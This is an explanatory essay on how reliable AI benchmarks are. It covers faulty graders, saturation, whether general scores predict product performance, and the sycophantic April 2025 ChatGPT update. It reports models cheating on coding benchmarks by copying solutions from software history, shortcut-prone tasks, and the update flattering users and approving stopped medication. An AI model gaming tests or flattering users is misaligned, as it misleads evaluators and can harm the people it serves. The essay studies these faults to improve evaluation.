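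SNIPS shows how both faults can affect the choice of a model. It is an older test of intent classification, the task of sorting a message into a category such as "play music" or "get weather" so that the software can choose its next action. Many customer-service products begin with this step. SNIPS has only seven categories, all typical of a home voice assistant.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 fairly small open-weight models on SNIPS and seven other sets of messages, giving the models no examples first. On SNIPS, 32 of the 41 scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS, but its combined score across all eight sets was only 0.208 out of 1. A company that chose it for its SNIPS result would have picked a model with less than a third of the best combined score, 0.660.

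Three of the other sets came from real messages to online businesses. The hardest, Powerplay11, came from a fantasy cricket company and had 53 categories, and the best model got 53.7% right. These sets are closer to the work of a shop's assistant than SNIPS is, and better models could still score higher on them. Scores were more spread out on the two easier sets, from a seller of health supplements and a seller of mattresses, than on Powerplay11, so the sets of middling difficulty gave the most information, as with the shop's tasks.

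MASSIVE, a large set of requests to a voice assistant, comes close to what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. No model scored above 80% on it, but Ganesh and colleagues could not separate any two of the top five with a paired test on 500 messages. Part of the difficulty may come from the categories. Confusing "play music" with "music query" was the most common error for 21 of the 41 models, from many different families, which suggests that the two labels overlap. One model scored zero because the test cut off every answer after 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model used all 20 on preliminary reasoning. Both problems make the test harder, but neither has much to do with how well a model understands customers.

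### How fast benchmarks fill up

Harder benchmarks often become too easy soon after release. In *KAIO*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the months between a benchmark's release and the first score above 80%. Models passed that mark on MMLU, a 2020 test of academic knowledge, after about 31 months. They took about 15 months on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions from 2023, and about three on KMMLU-Pro, a Korean test of professional knowledge from 2025.

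These intervals exaggerate the acceleration somewhat, because a benchmark that appears when models are already good at its subject starts closer to 80%. Benchmarks on which the best models began with low scores give a clearer picture:

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | 14 months |
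| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | under 1%, March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | about 6 months |

The early figures for the last two come from QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI. The later figures come from the announcement of OpenAI's new model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The model scored 99.9% with software adapted to it. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software, which is identical for every developer. By September 2026, ARC-AGI-3 therefore left almost no room for improvement when the software was adapted to the model, but plenty in the standard setting. A product team usually cares about the result with adapted software, since it can adapt its own software as it likes.

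FrontierMath scores are open to a different doubt, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, withheld the other 20. In two early runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in all, including five of the withheld ones, so OpenAI's access seems to have given that model no advantage. A score of 98% must also include nearly all of the withheld problems, so the benchmark really was almost completely solved in little more than a year.

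If tests made of research mathematics and puzzles designed to resist AI stayed difficult for 14 months or less, a product team should not expect its hard set to stay difficult for years. The shop's refund cases are surely easier than research mathematics, though they may stay difficult for other reasons, such as ambiguous policies or skilled impostors.

### Why harder is not always better

When models score near the top of a benchmark, people usually replace it with a harder one. But a task can be hard because it requires skill or because it is faulty, and as models improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures. Son and colleagues argue that when scores are above 80%, a difference of a few points is more likely to reflect mistakes in the benchmark than differences in ability.

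SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The model receives a bug report and the code as it was before programmers fixed the problem, and hidden tests check its solution. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version, and kept 500. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and according to Anthropic the best scores rose from 30% to more than 80% in one year. Progress then slowed, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

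OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task description did not mention. In one case the tests required a function with a particular name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests covered more than the description did. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three because the original programmers had fixed three at once.

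These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Most of the apparent room for improvement may therefore not have existed.

Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting had appeared in a later version of the software. To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce original solutions or exact wording for some tasks, and Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. They must have seen this material in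 training. The experiment doesn't show how much this raised their scores, but on a task with unreasonable tests, a model that remembers the answer has an obvious advantage over one that has to rely on programming skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement, but later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. By the lower count, 531 tasks were sound. The best model had passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

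Some of those passes probably came from tests that were too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that leniency was the most common fault. One task required a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the requirement. Other passes may have involved cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software's recorded history.

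A benchmark can have harder problems without having better tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the tests in coding benchmarks. The stronger tests showed that one in five supposedly solved SWE-bench tasks had a wrong solution. The method could strengthen the tests for 64.7% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a similar share to that on SWE-bench Verified, although the best agent's score on Pro was 33 points lower.

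CORE-Bench initially understated a model's ability. The benchmark asks an agent to run the code behind a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the hardest level, and after repairs it scored 95%. An Anthropic researcher found many of the problems. In one example Anthropic gives, a grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong.

Bad grading accounted for the smaller part of the difference. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, separates the two causes. Their first result used their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and turns it into an agent. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's less constrained scaffold, raised the score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%. Regrading eight tasks by hand and removing one that nobody could complete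 any more, because its data had disappeared from the internet, added another 17 points, for a final score of 95%.

The scaffold also changed which model looked better. With the makers' scaffold, the older Claude Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5, 51% to 42%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.1 lost almost ten points, while Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score. A team that tests a new model inside software built for the old one could easily reject the better model.

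The makers had not noticed the grading errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file of old results without running the code. The team fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones. The corrected benchmark was no harder for the best agents, one of which scored 100%, but passing it is better evidence that an agent has done the work.

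Anthropic describes a similar mistake by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

### What carries over to private suites

A company can't tell from these audits how likely its own suite is to be faulty. The review of 445 benchmarks covered conference papers, and a product team works under different pressures, with a narrower aim and usually less time. The saturation index is also a poor way to judge the team's suite, because it was made for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes and greatly overstates the saturation of a good small suite. When all 200 of the shop's tasks are hard and two versions score 40% and 60%, the gap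 is more than four standard errors wide, but the index would be 0.31, which counts as moderate saturation. The shop can instead use R, calculated with the real number of tasks and the paired standard error.

The finding about private test sets doesn't apply to the shop's refund tasks either, and it was based on only four sets. Developers still compete on a benchmark with hidden answers if it has a public leaderboard. But nobody outside the shop is trying to do well on its refund tasks, and if the shop keeps them off the internet, they are unlikely to end up in a model's training data.

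Every time the shop's own engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions to fix a failed task, they fit the product a little more closely to the suite. Nadgir and colleagues call this benchmark-specific adaptation, and it can raise the score without making the product better for customers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks separate from the rest. For the shop, this would mean a set of refund cases that the engineers never see while working on the instructions.

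A suite that every version passes can still be useful. On the corrected CORE-Bench, agents whose accuracy was statistically the same still differed in cost and in consistency between runs. Nadgir and colleagues also asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their confidence averaged 32% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A shop that planned to have its assistant call a person whenever the assistant reported low confidence could discover this problem on tasks the assistant already passes.

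The lesson about graders probably matters more for private suites than for public ones. Three engineers checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and thousands of outsiders could inspect it, yet it still took a year and a half to find the full extent of its faults. Few product teams can give their tests that much attention. Anthropic doesn't accept a score until somebody has examined the details of the eval and read some transcripts. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find graders that are too strict. A team also has to read a sample of the passes to find graders that are too lenient.

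## Whether general scores predict performance in use

A flawed benchmark could still be useful to the shop. Even if a reasoning test doesn't really measure reasoning, the models that score well on it might reliably make good refund assistants. In that case, the shop could choose a model from published scores and do much less testing of its own.

### How well one benchmark predicts another

The best argument for general capability tests is that a model that scores well on one tends to score well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, in areas including mathematics, coding, tool use and factual knowledge. Developers test each model on only some benchmarks, so 77% of the possible scores were missing. The researchers tried to predict the missing scores from the known ones.

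They first convert each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is then

x = μ + a(m) + c(b) + u(m)·v(b).

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and c(b) is the same for the benchmark. The last term allows for models that are unusually good or bad at certain kinds of task. Every model and every benchmark has two numbers, and the term multiplies each of the model's numbers by the benchmark's corresponding number and adds the two products. The software looks for the numbers that best fit the known scores.

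To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points. They could also predict most of a model's results from its scores on five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, Codeforces programming contests and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The median error was 3.9 points. When they predicted results for 27 newly released models using only older models' results and five scores from each new model, the median error was 4.8 points.

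Once a team knows a model's scores on five general tests, it will probably learn little from a sixth. The sixth score can usually be predicted from the other five to within about five points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software can move a score by more than that. They add that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails, or that it has seen the questions before. But if the shop has money for one more round of testing, it would almost certainly learn more from refund cases than from another science exam.

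The researchers also report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in the parts of the table that have no gaps, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because those parts are small. The one with 13 benchmarks contains only six models. Once the averages are subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors were bound to explain much of the variation. The experiment with hidden scores is more convincing because the method could have failed it.

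The errors also matter most when a team is choosing between models with similar scores. The predictions preserved 92.1% of the rankings between pairs of models with a margin of five points on the true scores, but the models on a team's shortlist are often less than five points apart.

### Why the scores rise together

Psychologists have long used latent factor models to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the simplest version, the score of model m on benchmark b is

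score = λ(b) × θ(m) + error,

where θ(m) is a hidden general ability and λ(b), the loading, is how strongly the benchmark reflects it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a first factor of this kind, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the top and small or old models at the bottom. Their second factor separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research, and it didn't rank models by strength.

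Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses often stands in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks measure different skills. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects several separate capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted better than an ordinary latent factor model and no longer had the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's size to its performance.

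If size and age produce much of the correlation, it will be weaker among models of similar size and age, which are the ones a team usually chooses between. Suppose general scores and success with refunds have a correlation r of 0.9 across all models, but the general scores of the shop's candidates are spread only a quarter as widely (u = 0.25). The correlation among the candidates is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.46.

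The general score accounts for 81% of the variation in refund performance across all models, but only 21% among the shop's candidates (these are the squared correlations). The effect is large, though the figures are rough because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter everywhere.

### Why a correlation does not settle a requirement

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether the shop's assistant is good enough, because correlation reflects the order of the models and not whether any of them reaches the level the shop requires. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a general test and stop 91%, 94% and 97% of impostors, the test ranks them perfectly, but the best model still pays three impostors in every hundred.

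A benchmark score also stays the same when the shop changes its product. If an engineer rewords the instructions and the assistant stops checking identities, the model's scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro won't change.

Some requirements are also less closely tied to general ability. All 133 benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table rise with the first factor, but the loadings range from 0.042 to 0.097. The five lowest include those for a benchmark called "Safety" and for FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers stick to a document it has been given, as the shop's assistant must stick to the policy page. A low loading doesn't prove that a benchmark measures something distinct, since noisy scores or a small number of tested models could also produce one. Still, the shop would be unwise to infer from a model's mathematics score that the model won't invent a refund policy.

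Conversely, a test with a specific name can measure mostly general ability. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* found that some safety benchmarks largely track capability. A developer could then present a higher score as progress on safety when it had only made the model more capable. The improvement may be real, and a more capable model may well follow the shop's rules better. But a team learns little about safety from such a benchmark that it couldn't learn from general scores. The weak loading of "Safety" in the newer table suggests that the study's finding doesn't apply to every safety benchmark.

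### Succeeding on a test and succeeding in each use

Average scores over many tasks mainly show what a model can do, but customers depend on what it does each time. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a programming model from OpenAI, the same task 20 times. The task came from a 2016 contest for statisticians. Working from written instructions and without seeing the data, each entrant had to write a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had generated the outcomes, so they knew the right answers.

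Three of the model's 20 programs crashed. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, though none matched the best. Five were wildly wrong, with typical errors ranging from about 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations of the outcome. On that scale, an effect of 0.8 counts as large. These errors came from subtle mistakes, such as weighting the sample incorrectly.

The model can write a reasonable program for this task, but somebody who asked for one program and used it would have had only a 40% chance of getting a reasonable one. An ordinary pass rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. Paying out $101 and paying out $10,100 both break the $100 limit, but the second mistake costs the shop a hundred times as much.

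The experiment covers one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. The comparison with people is also less fair than it appears, because the human entries came from different teams of experts and don't show how much one expert's work would vary over 20 attempts. The variation in the model's own work is clear without that comparison.

### Medical advice from chatbots

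A test can cover exactly the knowledge a product needs and still predict its usefulness badly, because it leaves out the product's users. Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute, for example, doubted that clean, straightforward medical questions were a good guide to how well chatbots worked for real patients, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

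Mahdi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, which the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes. Nearly 1,300 people, most without medical training, received a detailed description of a patient, for example a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do next, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. The researchers and a group of doctors drew up ten such scenarios, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

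Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes a study in which some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group could use anything else, such as an internet search. People with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group. The same kind of model did well in standard tests without human users.

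The researchers found three reasons for the difference. People often didn't know what information the chatbot needed. Small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers. The chatbots also mixed good advice with bad, and people struggled to tell them apart. None of these difficulties arises when a researcher gives the model a complete description and marks its answer.

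Participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or their usual sources, so the comparison is strong evidence that these chatbots gave them no large advantage, though it doesn't rule out a small one. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness, and real patients know their own symptoms better but may be more frightened. Newer chatbots might ask better questions.

The trial shows that a chatbot can score well on tests and still do poorly in use, but it doesn't show that test scores are useless for ranking chatbots. Three chatbots are too few to measure how closely test scores are related to results in use. The chatbot that did best on medical exams may also have done best with patients, even if all three were disappointing.

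The shop's tests would have the same weakness if they all came from the help desk's training manual, where the customers in the examples are well prepared. Real customers may start with "my kettle's broken" and leave out other details because they don't know they matter.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming allows a direct comparison between benchmark scores and performance in use, because open-source projects already have a standard for acceptable work. The people who maintain a project read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned, uses automated tests to judge changes instead.

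For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by five AI models. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and said they would merge only 68% of them. Such decisions evidently vary a lot. METR allows for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24 points below the automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

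METR's margin of error for the gap leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 fixes, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%. Redoing the adjustment with these limits gives a gap of about 16 to 29 points, so there is clearly a gap, though its exact size is uncertain.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the bug or broke other parts of the code, even though they had passed the automated tests. A benchmark score can therefore rise without much benefit to the user. Claude Opus 4 passed the automated tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but maintainers would have merged only slightly more of its work, because much of the gain was working code that they rejected for its poor quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar scores, passing on 61 and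 63 tasks, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review. The maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change include new tests, which favoured the models. However, they may have recognised some of the old human fixes, which would have made the models look worse by comparison. Each of these points affects the size of the gap, but none obviously explains all of it.

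### Building the maintainer's standard into the test

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that grades directly on maintainers' criteria, which automated tests may miss. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, developed the benchmark. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks based on their own code and spent more than 40 hours on each.

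Every task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it receives a weighted total that also covers lesser matters such as style. Code checks whether the change works and whether it touches files it shouldn't. It also runs the agent's new tests on the unrepaired program, where a useful test should fail. A language model judges readability and design. Before accepting a task, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution past the criteria and writes a valid but unusual solution to make sure it passes.

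One task required a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The user would see the same text, so the solution would have passed an automated test of the program's output. But it failed the maintainer's criteria, because if somebody later changed where the new function sent its output, the first line of each of these warnings would go to one place and the rest to another.

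Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version of FrontierCode with larger changes, more projects and 43% more blockers per task. It also places more weight on unstated requirements. For example, the instructions might report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

Unstated requirements were also a fault of SWE-bench Verified, where some hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote many of those tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. An agent can find the second bug by reading the code but has no way to guess the function name. Deciding which unstated requirements an agent could discover takes judgement, which is a good reason to have maintainers write the criteria.

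Cognition ran eight models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0:

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Rank on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Rank on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
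| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

Version 1.1 predicted the order of the models on version 2.0 fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but was much worse at predicting the gaps between their scores. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on version 1.1 and by 17 on version 2.0, and the range from best to worst grew from 11 points to 28. A team that had used version 1.1 to treat the top seven or eight models as roughly interchangeable would have been badly wrong about how they compare on harder work.

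SWE-2 fell from third to sixth, but it had led the sixth-placed model by only three points on version 1.1. The main part of that version has 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and a three-point gap on so few tasks can easily be chance.

FrontierCode is much closer to the maintainer's requirement than SWE-bench Verified is, but its score is still only a prediction of maintainers' decisions, because they write their criteria in advance and don't read each model's work. METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted, so no fixed list of criteria could match every real decision.

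### When rankings change on hidden tests

A ranking may also fail to carry over to new tasks of roughly the same kind. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a contest to build agents for industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. All the teams used the same language model and could see their scores on 11 public scenarios while they worked. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

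In one track, teams improved how the agent planned its work, and the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 entries. In the other, teams improved how the agent carried out a plan, and the correlation was −0.13 across 13 entries. The team with the highest public score in that track fell from 72.7% to 45.5% on the hidden test, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

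Each of the 11 scenarios is worth 9 points, so these swings amount to only two or three scenarios. The leader went from eight successes to five, and the other two each went from five to seven. A score near 55% on 11 tasks has a standard error of 15 points, so chance alone could have changed the order even if the hidden scenarios had tested exactly the same skills. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the −0.13 correlation and treats the result as only suggestive.

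The average score in the planning track also fell by 11 points on the hidden scenarios. Unfamiliar equipment may explain some of the drop, and the way scores were selected probably explains some too. Each team could submit many times, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The shop would have the same problem if it tried 30 versions of its instructions on the same refund tasks and reported the best score.

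The choice of winner also depended on how the organisers combined the results. They meant to give a tenth of the weight to a measure of whether answers had the right meaning. But this measure ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect on the combined score. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place. The analysts tried 80 combinations of scale and weights, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

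The contest is therefore weak evidence that rankings fail to carry over, but much better evidence that 11 scenarios are too few to produce a ranking. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks, in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. The article proposes ranking agents partly by how little their positions change on held-out tasks, other types of equipment and reworded requests. This proposal has not yet been tested in a controlled study.

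### Where general scores predict well

Examples of failure can make general scores look worse than they are. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which systems did well on tests and disappointed in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection can't show how often it happens. Some cases also have little to do with general capability tests. One involves a hospital prediction system that missed 67% of sepsis cases. It was not a language model, and the misleading score came from its developer's own validation.

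General scores sometimes predict people's preferences very well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite MixEval, a compact benchmark whose questions resemble what people ask on the web. Its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. But *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI did not necessarily rank higher in Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. The most likely explanation is that MixEval's questions are much closer to what the voters were asking. Even so, a high place in such a ranking shows only that people like a model's answers, and people can like an assistant that fails the product's requirements, as an impostor would like one that paid them without checking their identity.

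General scores can also identify models that are far too weak, provided they correlate strongly with performance on the product's own tasks. Suppose one model scores two standard deviations below another on a general test, and scores on both the test and the product's tasks follow a bell curve. If the correlation between the two kinds of score is 0.85, the top of the range for the six agent benchmarks, the lower-scoring model has only about a 1% chance of being the better one for the product. At 0.32, the bottom of the range, it has a 32% chance. A shop considering 20 models could therefore safely use published scores to drop the weakest if the correlation is high, but would risk discarding the best refund assistant if it is low. The shop can only find out which is the case by running its own refund tasks on several models, including one or two with unimpressive general scores.

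## Releases that passed their evaluations and failed users

Developers sometimes explain in detail how a release with good test results went wrong. OpenAI did so for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, and Anthropic for changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, in March and April 2026. These post-mortems are among the closest views outsiders get of how a large company uses its evaluation suite, but they are a biased sample, because a company writes one when enough users have complained and decides what to disclose. They can show how a suite misleads a team, but not how often. Better public evidence is scarce. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in what outsiders know about whether models follow their developers' written rules.

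### A ChatGPT update that users preferred

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

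OpenAI ran four kinds of test before the release. Its offline evaluations, which use stored tasks instead of real users, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and habits. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge how it felt, which OpenAI calls a vibe check.

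*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the choice in more detail, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

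The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal results, but OpenAI has an interest in making the warning seem less clear.

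OpenAI released HH anyway, because the users who tried it had liked it. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) points out that doubts about personality could not stop a launch the way a failed safety test could. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that having so many makes it easy to believe nothing important is missing.

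Users noticed the change straight away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT also complimented people who said they had stopped taking their medication. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

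Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI restored. The company did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

This release is a clear case of requirement mismatch. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's suite doesn't seem to have been too easy, because engineers could use its scores to narrow many candidates to a handful, but those scores measured other qualities.

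The A/B test probably made the choice worse. If people tend to prefer flattery, a company that picks the most popular of several versions will tend to pick a flattering one.

OpenAI's tests did not match the requirement it had published in the Model Spec, though one could argue that the Spec was not its real requirement. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company, and if OpenAI mainly wanted people to come back, its tests matched that aim fairly well. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field thought the change was intentional. Lambert thinks a training and evaluation error is more likely, partly because people who shape models' behaviour at several companies said they were not considering user retention.

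OpenAI also says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the offline scores may have been accurate for everything they covered.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Later results suggest that it could have been informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months after the rollback, gives offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so the offline test predicted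 the change in real use quite well.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader and still be sycophantic. If OpenAI used a similar grader on the live conversations, both measurements could contain the same error.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The Claude Code failures came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three separate changes. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so a benchmark run through the API would not have detected the problems.

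| Change | In effect (2026) | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Answers that seemed less intelligent |
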